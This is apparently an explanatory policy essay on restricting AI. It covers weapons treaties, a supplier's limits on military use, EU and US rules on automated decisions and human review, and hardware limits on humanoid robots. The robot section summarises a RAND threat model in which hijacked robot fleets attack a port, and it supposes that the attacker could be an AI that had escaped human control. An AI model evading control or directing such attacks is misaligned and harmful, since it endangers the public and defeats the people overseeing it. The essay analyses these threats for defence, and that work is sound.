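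The protocol banning blinding lasers has no inspections, and no army is known to have adopted such lasers as a standard weapon, but their military value was modest. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after signing it. Autonomous weapons are more useful to an army than blinding lasers and easier to hide than most biological weapons factories, so a treaty that relied on trust would probably restrain only governments that already meant to keep it. Of the four premises, the weapons ban satisfies the one about definition but not the one about observation.

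### A supplier that tried to set the limit

Companies that sell AI to armies can limit its use through their contracts, without a treaty. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried this with the American defence department, from which it won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Early in 2026 the department insisted that its AI suppliers permit all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to allow two: the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

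Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, but that such weapons may one day prove important for defence. The department replied that the military follows the law and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations it may carry out. That argument deserves some weight, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. It is less persuasive when the law permits what the company fears, as American policy does with autonomous weapons.

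On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. As of April, Anthropic was still shut out of defence contracts.

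OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. Its published terms ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Unlike Anthropic's condition, which would have stayed the same if policy changed, this limit becomes weaker whenever the department relaxes its policy, as it may do in the update ordered in June.

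A supplier's refusal can delay an army, especially if its staff already depend on the product, but it can do little more while a competitor is willing to sell. The supplier may also be unable to tell whether the customer keeps to the contract, because software on a secret military network need not send any logs back to the company. For some tasks, an army can do without a supplier. A small drone can recognise a lorry using a narrow vision model, which the army can train itself or adapt from an open-weight one, rather than Claude or ChatGPT.

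## Forbidding machines to decide for people

Some laws forbid machines to decide alone on matters such as benefits and loans. The official who approves a benefit decision or the bank clerk who confirms a loan refusal is in a similar position to the army officer with ten seconds per target. Unlike most restrictions that campaigners propose for AI, this ban has been in force in Europe for years, so courts have had to interpret its wording.

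### From advice to decision

Suppose a city uses software to handle applications for housing benefit. The software could play any of four parts:

- It advises if it summarises the file or estimates the applicant's income and an official works out the answer.
- It recommends if it proposes to grant or refuse the benefit and nothing happens until an official adopts the proposal.
- It decides subject to review if its refusal takes effect by itself but an official can reverse it later.
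- It decides alone if nobody checks the refusal before or afterwards.

As a rough test, software is making the decision if applicants still get an answer while the official is on holiday, and only advising if they have to wait for the official to return.

The test fails when an official is present but approves every recommendation the software makes. In practice the software is then making the decisions, even though nobody has changed the program or the job descriptions. Most of the legal difficulty comes from this case.

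### Article 22, element by element

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

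The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble says that the word may include a "measure", and gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

The word "solely" causes the most trouble, because a company could try to escape the article by having a clerk press a button. Guidance from the European data protection authorities rules this out and requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. A Dutch court applied much the same test to Uber, whose systems had flagged four drivers for suspected fraud before the company deactivated their accounts. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that, for three of the drivers, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown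 that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overturn the result. It mattered a great deal that Uber bore the burden of proof, because the drivers would have found it very hard to prove that the reviewers were a formality.

A decision has a legal effect if, for example, it ends a contract or denies somebody a benefit the law provides. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but covers the loss of a loan or a chance at a job. A film recommendation would not normally qualify.

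There are three exceptions. A machine may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

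The exceptions in Article 22 are wide. A bank whose customers have validly consented can let software refuse their loans, as long as a member of staff reviews a refusal if the customer asks.

### When a score is itself a decision

Many companies buy a prediction from another firm and then act on it, which makes it unclear who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

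SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It puts each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

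The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone was treated as making the automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it. The lender would have to, but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls this the score's "determining role", since a bad score would in effect always lead to a refusal.

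The same SCHUFA score can therefore be a decision for one lender and only advice for another. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score surely draws strongly on it, but a bank that refuses 60% of them after its staff have looked at payslips and savings might not. The court set no percentage. SCHUFA cannot tell from its own records which kind of bank it is dealing with, so an inspector would need the lender's files.

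In February 2025 the court went further in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused to extend a customer's contract because of the agency's automated assessment, as Langenbucher and Bauer recount in *Explaining Credit Scores*. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of which data about her the agency had used and how, and that a page of formulas was not enough. SCHUFA has since simplified its scoring and opened a free account where people can see their data, according to PwC Legal. These duties to explain may help more people than the prohibition, because anyone who wants to contest a score has to know what went into it.

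### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not forbid the systems to decide. The overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

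The two laws therefore apply different tests to the same recruitment software. Under Article 22, a regulator asks whether a person took a meaningful part in rejecting a particular applicant, while Article 14 concerns whether the product gave people a fair chance to step in. An employer could buy software that meets Article 14 and still breach Article 22 by telling its staff to accept every result.

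The AI Act comes closest to requiring a human decision in its rules for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 otherwise leaves it to be decided case by case how many reviewers are needed and how much time they need.

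The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect in July, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The duties for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, now start in December 2027.

### Europe and Britain in December 2026

Article 22 itself has not changed, but it may soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions and make such decisions easier. The proposal would reword the article to say when they are allowed. It would also widen the exception for contracts, so that a company could rely on it even if a person could have made the decision.

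The member states resisted the rewording. Their first draft left the structure of Article 22 unchanged, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In a later draft, dated 21 May, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the governments, kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions but brought back the wider exception for contracts. Under that draft, a company would have to use the least intrusive automated method if several worked equally well.

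That exception could matter more than the rewording. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the Commission's proposal to the Uber case. At present, if people could do the work equally well, that counts against a company's claim that it had to automate. Under the proposal, that alone would no longer be enough to defeat the claim, so Uber could argue that its contracts with drivers required automated fraud detection even if its staff could have done the work. Drivers could still ask for a person to intervene, but only after losing their accounts.

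Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two will then negotiate, so the omnibus's changes to the GDPR are still pending.

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets a stricter rule for platform workers. According to the news site EUbusiness, it forbids companies such as Uber from dismissing people on the decision of an algorithm. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account, with no exception for contracts or consent. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.

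Britain has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British company may now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect people, provided the company informs them about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The law firm Littler expects the change to make automation significantly easier for employers in Britain than in the EU.

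The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. This power could make the rule clearer, but it would also let a government that wanted more automation count a very quick check as meaningful.

### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. States have passed laws about particular decisions, and some forbid more than the European rule does.

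| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California, health insurance (SB 1120) | In force since January 2025 | Only a physician or other qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary |
| Arizona, health insurance (HB 2175) | In force since July 2026 | A medical director must personally review such a refusal |
| Illinois, therapy (HB 1806) | In force since August 2025 | AI may not conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions by itself |
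| Nevada, mental health (AB 406) | In force since July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as able to provide professional mental health care |
| Illinois, employment (HB 3773) | In force since January 2026 | Employers must disclose their use of AI and may not use it in ways that discriminate |
| California, privacy regulations | Adopted; duties on automated decisions begin in January 2027 | Businesses must give notice of significant automated decisions and usually let people opt out |
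| California, employment (SB 7) | Vetoed in October 2025 | Would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers |

The health insurance laws require a person to make the decision only when treatment is refused, so software can still approve treatment in seconds. This is sensible because patients rarely need protection from an approval.

Illinois goes furthest because its therapy law bars AI from holding therapy conversations with clients as well as from making decisions about their treatment. A therapist may use AI for paperwork, or to draft a treatment plan that the therapist reviews and approves. The law protects people from bad AI therapy, but it would also deny them good AI therapy, even if they could not afford a human therapist. Both states' laws are harder to apply to a general chatbot that comforts an unhappy user without calling itself a therapist.

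Illinois's employment law does not require a human to make any decision. California's SB 7 would have required a human to decide dismissals, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling its restrictions overly broad. California's privacy regulations define what a human reviewer must do. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the decision counts as automated. This test is clearer than a requirement for "meaningful" human involvement, though a business still judges initially whether it passes.

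New York City's experience suggests that many companies will judge generously whether their staff keep enough discretion. Since 2023, employers there have had to publish bias audits of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, or may have decided that their recruiters kept enough discretion to fall outside the law, but nobody outside a company could tell why it had published no audit.

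### Why insist on a human decision

SCHUFA judged OQ by how other people with similar characteristics had behaved. People who object to this on grounds of dignity want a human to consider each applicant's own circumstances, and would still object if the predictions were accurate. But a human lender also generalises from previous customers, and may do so less consistently. The argument from dignity is stronger for decisions that involve mercy or moral judgement, such as sentencing, than for deciding whether somebody can repay €2,000.

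Contestability means being able to challenge a decision and get it changed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, shows what happens without it. The government's software estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and sent debt notices to people whose earnings had simply been uneven. Recipients had to prove the sums wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government eventually cancelled or repaid about A$1.7 billion. A person checking each debt first would probably have noticed many of the errors, but a quick and fair appeal would also have helped. Contestability therefore supports a right to explanation and review more clearly than a ban on automated first decisions.

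As with weapons, it is easier to hold somebody accountable when a named official made the decision. But the official may take the blame for a system they could not control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An agency that wants real accountability also has to hold responsible the managers who bought the software and set the workload.

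The fear of losing control is about how many decisions machines make in total. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to run them. If machines gradually took over lending, hiring and administration, this dependence would weaken, even if each replacement was reasonable and no machine rebelled. Article 22 of the GDPR does little to prevent this, because it protects individuals one at a time and lets them consent to automated decisions. A limit meant to keep people in control would probably reserve whole functions for them, such as passing sentence or setting a central bank's interest rate, even if the individuals affected preferred a machine.

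Human decisions, however, can be slow, inaccurate and biased. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated the effect of letting an algorithm choose which defendants in New York City to release before trial. The algorithm could have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed appearances. On those estimates, a ban on automated decisions would keep people in jail who could be released without increasing missed appearances.

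The result does not hold everywhere. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied a randomised trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw an algorithm's recommendations in only some cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them worse. A legislature that cares mainly about accuracy should therefore want evidence about the particular task.

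### Whether a human reviewer changes the outcome

Governments often address the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the software, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that the evidence showed people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies could also do harm by making flawed systems look safe and shifting blame to front-line staff. Green would instead require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works before adopting either.

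Experiments since then mostly support this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced group classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Training and competence evidently help, as the AI Act assumes, but the most experienced radiologists still misclassified more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions.

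Reviewers can also adopt an AI system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job candidates of different races. Without AI advice, they picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When simulated AI recommendations strongly favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake, so the effect in a real office could be smaller. It could also be larger, since a recruiter who disagrees with the software may have to justify the disagreement to a manager.

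People can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine that was right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges made worse decisions than the algorithm would have. The other 10% made better and fairer decisions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. Combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. A human reviewer is therefore likely to add less accuracy as AI improves. This does not affect the arguments from dignity and accountability, but a legislator who relies on them should say so and not promise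 fewer mistakes.

### Two hundred recommendations a day

Suppose an official in a city benefits office approves 200 machine recommendations a day. If meals and meetings take up one hour of an eight-hour day, the official has 2.1 minutes for each. If a file takes 12 minutes to read properly, the official can read only 35 and approves the other 165 without a proper reading.

The city could hire five more officials or divide the work as the American insurance laws do. If 30 of the 200 recommendations are refusals, reading those properly takes six hours, leaving an hour to spot-check the approvals. Most of the approvals would then be automated decisions. Because granting a benefit also has a legal effect, the city would need one of Article 22's exceptions to cover them.

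An auditor would begin with the computer's record of how long each file was open. Sometimes this is enough to show that nobody read the file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case when signing off refusals in batches, and refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Longer times prove less, because an official can leave a file open without reading it.

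The most obvious figure to ask for is the override rate, the share of recommendations that the official rejects. If it stays at zero for months, the official is either checking nothing or working with nearly perfect software. But a higher rate can also mislead. Say the software gets 10 of a day's 200 cases wrong. The official catches four of the errors but wrongly reverses four of the 190 correct recommendations. The override rate is 4%, which looks reasonable, yet the office still makes 10 mistakes a day, as many as it would without the official. A manager who feared an audit could also produce the same rate by telling staff to reject one case in 25.

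The auditor therefore needs to know which overrides were correct. One way to find out is to give a sample of files to a second official who cannot see the recommendation, and compare the answers. The auditor could also plant errors by reversing the recommendation on 50 real files with clear answers over a month, then count how many the official noticed and correct the rest before they reached an applicant. If the official caught 20, the true detection rate would probably lie between about a quarter and just over half. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who simply accepts the recommendations, but not to rank two careful reviewers.

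A benefits office keeps its files, so an auditor with legal access can test an official's review by presenting the same case twice or planting errors. Inspectors of autonomous weapons have no comparable test, because they cannot rerun an attack. An ordinary audit office could test officials this way, but neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 14 of the AI Act sets a minimum time per case or a detection rate that reviewers must reach. The tests would also reveal little about dignity, because an official could catch every planted error by comparing two numbers on a screen without considering the applicant at all.

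## Limiting the hardware of humanoid robots

Some proposals would limit a humanoid robot's body, onboard computer or radio link as well as its software, because the robot can carry out its decisions itself. It can open doors, pick things up and carry them away, whereas a program that refuses somebody housing benefit depends on people to act on the refusal.

Specialised robots have injured and killed factory workers, but their construction limits what each one can do. A welding arm bolted to the floor can hurt only people within its reach. A hacker who takes over a robot vacuum cleaner can use it to film a home and perhaps trip somebody up. A humanoid can climb the stairs and use anything made for human hands, including gas taps and kitchen knives. A hacker can replace the software that sets most of a humanoid's limits, but cannot remotely change the hardware that mostly limits a specialised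 machine.

### Many robots hijacked at once

In a September 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer and colleagues count driverless cars and drones as robots too. Their main fear is that many machines will share one flaw. An attacker who found it could give orders to all of them, and each would carry out its orders intelligently without a human operator. AGI would make this easier by helping to find the flaw and then directing the robots.

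The threats the paper describes range from one criminal using a robot to stalk or extort money from a victim to a state waging a "robotics insurgency". In the most detailed scenario, robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other vehicles block the roads to emergency services, and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of America's container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow if robots had by then replaced many of the people who knew how to do the work. The attacker could also be an AI that had escaped human control.

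The first step of such an attack has already happened on a small scale. The law firm K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes the incidents that the US government cites. In early 2026 a flaw let outsiders reach the cameras, microphones and floor maps of thousands of home robots, reportedly up to 7,000. An exploit from September 2025 let an attacker take over a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree and scan for others nearby, so it might have spread from robot to robot.

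Those incidents involved spying or remote access, and today's humanoids would be poor at a physical attack. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, says in KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* that they are good at walking and backflips but have very poor motor skills, and that practical work is at least ten years away. Manufacturers also shipped only around 15,000 humanoids in 2025 (Chan, 2026, *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*). Hijacked cars and drones are probably the greater danger for the next few years.

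Vermeer and colleagues still favour acting now, because manufacturers can change designs and standards cheaply while the industry is young. Some humanoids are already reaching homes. The American company Figure AI began testing its third model in homes in late 2025, and Unitree sells a humanoid for $4,900 (Ingold, 2026, *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*).

### RAND's pyramid

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the remedies in a pyramid with three layers:

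1. At the base is safe design. A robot should work reliably around people and, if it breaks down, go somewhere it can wait safely, such as the side of the road. People should monitor the crucial points of any hazardous operation.
2. The middle layer is security, which means preventing both hacking and physical tampering, such as removing a safety feature or attaching dangerous equipment.
3. At the top are laws, including liability, compulsory standards and, for the worst combinations of features, bans.

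The base relies mainly on responsible manufacturers, so the law has to deal with the others.

RAND proposes that a robot should have only the capabilities its task needs, a principle from cybersecurity, where engineers call it least functionality. Under this principle, anyone who wants to add a capability should have to justify it. For example, a robot that never handles objects should have no hands.

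The right limits also depend on where the robot works. The paper would generally allow robot vacuum cleaners in homes with few rules, restrict them more on military bases and ban them from the Oval Office, where the risk of spying far outweighs the labour saved. Other candidates for a ban include large autonomous drones that could crash into crowds, and fully automated operations that make and deliver hazardous materials.

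The firmest proposal is a ban on producing or selling armed, generally capable, AGI-enabled robots for civilians. (Military ones would fall under the rules for autonomous weapons.) The ban would cost the economy little, and inspectors could easily spot a gun bolted to a robot dog. It would achieve less for humanoids, because one with good hands can pick up a gun. The wording also excludes a remotely controlled robot with a rifle, which is not AGI-enabled, so a government would do better to adopt the paper's broader suggestion of forbidding all civilian and commercial robots to carry weapons. Vermeer and colleagues do not say whether police robots would count as civilian.

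### Force, onboard computing and connection

The paper also gives examples of rules for ordinary mobile robots. Governments could consider them, but as the paper warns, few if any such restrictions come without an economic cost. Most of the examples concern one of three things:

- **Force.** Some robots would have limits on speed, range of motion and torque, which is turning force. A gardening robot would move slowly, and a robot that cares for elderly people would have a weak grip.
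- **Onboard computing.** A robot would carry only the processing power its task needs. A related rule would ban AGI from the controller, the software that moves the robot, and require narrow AI there instead. AGI could not write or download a controller without a person's authorisation and supervision.
- **Connection.** A robot would accept wireless signals only from authorised, encrypted sources. It would take software updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station.

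A limit on force works whoever controls the robot, as long as it is built into the motors and gears. If it exists only in software, a hijacker can remove it. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the robot's speed. A 60 kg robot has 30 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second, but about 520 at 15 km/h, a running pace. A slow, weak robot is therefore much less likely to injure somebody by hitting them, though it could still start a fire.

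The computing limit restricts what the robot can work out for itself, and the connection limit restricts who can communicate with it. Each limit can fail if it is used alone. If a robot has a powerful computer but no wireless link, it could still receive a malicious program at its charging station and keep operating even if the authorities shut down every network. A robot with a weak computer and a good link can take orders from a more powerful machine elsewhere.

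The connection rules also conflict with each other. Vermeer and colleagues suggest restricting wireless reception but also requiring receivers for keep-away signals, shutdown commands and direction by a human controller. These receivers would help police stop a malfunctioning robot, but each one gives attackers another possible way in. Someone who could forge the shutdown command could stop every delivery robot in a city. Allowing updates only by cable would slow the installation of an attacker's software, but it would also delay the security fixes needed to keep the attacker out.

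### How large a model fits inside a robot

The NVIDIA Jetson T5000 is a processor module for robots. In July 2026, an NVIDIA vice-president called it the most powerful one for humanoids (郑, 2026, *英伟达发布多款物理AI产品，两款机器人计算模组明年上市*). According to NVIDIA's datasheet, it has 128 GB of memory, reads 273 GB from it per second and uses at most 130 watts.

To run a model, the module has to hold the model's weights in memory. Developers often save space by storing each weight in four bits, or half a byte. At that size, 128 GB would hold 256 billion weights if nothing else needed the space. If the operating system, the cameras and the model's working memory take 28 GB, the remaining 100 GB would hold a model with 200 billion weights.

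Such a model would be slow, normally producing fewer than three tokens a second, because an ordinary language model uses all its weights for every token and the module would have to read 100 GB each time. Smaller models run at useful speeds. In NVIDIA's tests with up to eight requests at once, the module produced about 13 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model and 151 with an 8-billion-parameter one. It produced 226 with a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token.

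The largest open-weight models do not fit in the T5000's memory. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters and would need 500 GB. But smaller models can still be capable. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best models able to run on one gaming chip, the RTX 5090, matched the strongest models in the world from six to twelve months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models for the tests. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, a quarter of the T5000's.

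A limit on memory would also be difficult to set. In July 2026 NVIDIA announced a smaller module, the T3000, with only 32 GB. The company says it runs language and robot models about as well as the T5000. A legal maximum of 64 GB would exclude the T5000 but allow the T3000. The robot manufacturers UBTech and Agile Robots have also cut their software's memory use by up to 15 GB and moved from a 64 GB module to a 32 GB one.

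Suppose a law limits robots to 16 GB of memory. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Edge, which interprets images and generates movements for robots, has 4 billion parameters and would take up 8 GB even at 16 bits per weight. A far larger model in a data centre could process the robot's images and send it an instruction, such as to put the red box on the second shelf, and the small model would then generate the arm movements.

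This division of labour suits the way engineers build humanoids. NVIDIA describes four layers of software, ranging from reading the sensors and driving the motors to planning complex tasks. Balance and movement need an almost immediate response, so they have to run on the robot, but planning can tolerate a delay. Even a slow connection of 200 kilobits per second would carry a 100-character instruction in four thousandths of a second and a 50-kilobyte photograph in two seconds.

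A person can also control a robot remotely. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics hires out humanoids for $30 an hour to clean homes under the supervision of remote human operators, according to KQED. Limiting the robot's own computer would not stop a criminal who took over the operator's controls.

A limit on a robot's onboard computing power is useful mainly in an emergency. The robot then needs a remote model to carry out complicated plans, so the authorities can stop a hijacked fleet from doing so if they cut the network or find the data centre running the model. They would have to notice the attack in time, and a network shutdown would also disrupt hospitals and ambulances. In ordinary use, the limit could make security worse, because a robot that cannot interpret its own camera images has to send them to somebody else's computer. Limiting the remote model would require a cap on computing power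 in data centres.

### The American rule on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment in the United States, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. New models of listed equipment cannot get the authorisation they need for sale. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the security agencies' reasons include spying, attacks on critical infrastructure and the danger that somebody could "remotely commandeer the robots". Shops may still sell models the FCC has already authorised, owners may keep using theirs, and the rule does not affect purchases by the federal government.

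The definition covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), work at a distance from their operator, and have a sensor, controlling software and a connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. It excludes drones, cars and fixed industrial arms, among other things. It mentions AI model weights, whether on the robot or elsewhere, but sets no limit on their number or on the computer that runs them.

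Whether the rule covers a robot depends on where the robot and its components are made. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot is exempt if it is made in the United States and domestic components account for more than 65% of its total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. An American company that met these conditions could build a humanoid with the same motors, computer and software as a banned Chinese one without having to apply for an exemption.

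The defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, can exempt a foreign robot, but applicants must commit to moving production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. That makes the rule an industrial policy as well as a security measure, and China's foreign ministry called it protectionism. The rule could reduce the risk of a foreign government ordering a manufacturer to sabotage its own robots, an important risk because Chinese companies make about 85% of humanoids. It offers less protection against a flaw in an American design.

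The FCC has already had to make exceptions. Its ordinary rules would have blocked even security updates for already authorised foreign robots, so on the same day it waived those rules for software changes that protect consumers. In October it gave Intel a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting chip production, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026).

### China, San Mateo and the technical standards

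China's industry ministry published a national standards system for humanoid robots in February 2026. It is closer to RAND's ideas because it deals with what the robot can do to people. Robotics & Automation News reports that it includes emergency stops, limits on force, and protection against overheating batteries. A robot that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation must default to a safe state, for instance by freezing or slowly lowering its arms. The system also includes guidance on when a person should intervene. It has a commercial purpose too, since common specifications make parts cheaper to combine.

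Force limits depend partly on touch sensors. Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of the manufacturer Agibot who helps lead the standards committee, says that touch matters in nearly 80% of the industrial tasks that people do well and traditional automation does poorly. Touch sensors still lack a common standard. A robot with a poor sensor may squeeze somebody's hand without detecting it, so a limit built into the motor is safer than one that relies on the sensor.

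A much more modest plan in San Mateo County, California, would require companies to pay for permits before putting humanoids to work. The county's supervisors voted in 2026 to have staff draft the ordinance. Ray Mueller, who wrote the resolution, wants data on where the robots are and on risks such as job losses, and would spend the fees on fighting lithium-ion battery fires. He told KQED that the plan is not meant to prohibit the technology or even put guardrails on it. A register of where the robots are could still help the police find a particular model after someone discovered a flaw in it.

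International standards cover parts of the problem. Ingold lists ISO 13482 for personal-care robots, ISO 25785-1 for two-legged robots in industrial workplaces, and IEC 62443 for the cybersecurity of networked industrial equipment. None was written for a home humanoid that runs a general AI model.

| Rule | Main aim | Force | Onboard computing | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC listing | Keep out new foreign models | No limit | No cap | No limit, but a faster link helps bring a robot under the rule |
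| China's standards system | Safe, compatible robots | Limits | No cap | Safe behaviour if the link fails |
| San Mateo's plan | Tracking and fire response | No limit planned | No cap planned | No limit planned |
| ISO robot standards | Physical safety around people | Safety requirements | No cap | Not the main subject |
| IEC 62443 | Cybersecurity | No limit | No cap | Security requirements |

None of these rules caps a robot's computing power. RAND's suggestion on that point remains a proposal.

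### Lost usefulness

The most serious objection is the economic cost that RAND warns of. A care robot with a grip too weak to crush a patient's arm may also be unable to lift the patient out of bed. A robot without a good onboard computer may stand idle whenever the Wi-Fi fails.

Vermeer and colleagues accept this and reply that most limits should depend on the setting. A hospital could use a strong, slow hoist for lifting and a weaker mobile robot for fetching things. Force limits would hardly hinder a machine that folds laundry, but would greatly hinder one that carries rubble after an earthquake. Ingold would set stricter requirements as a robot's physical abilities and autonomy increase, with the strictest for humanoids that care for children, patients or elderly people. Under either scheme, a family that buys one specialised machine for each job will probably still pay more than a family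 that buys one humanoid.

### Designs that meet the letter of a rule

Manufacturers can also design robots to fall outside a legal definition. The U.S. Senate's *ROBOT Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to stop federal agencies from buying humanoids from China and certain other countries, defines a humanoid partly by its human shape and its ability to understand spoken or written commands. A strong robot with four legs and two arms might not count as human-shaped, and even an exact copy of a human body would not meet the definition if it took commands only through a menu.

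The FCC avoided that problem by leaving shape out of its definition, but the definition is so wide that it also covers robot vacuum cleaners (Tom's Hardware, *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*). A manufacturer could also escape the definition by fitting a radio limited to 190 kilobits per second, which could still carry more than 23,000 characters of instructions every second. A limit on onboard memory would be just as easy to avoid, because the manufacturer could put the main computer in the charging dock.

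The best way to enforce a limit on a robot's strength is to test the finished machine. A laboratory can measure its hardest strike with a force sensor, and the result does not depend on whether anyone calls the machine a humanoid. Limits on computing and connectivity are harder to enforce this way, because an owner can plug in another computer or radio after the test.

### Too many machines to inspect

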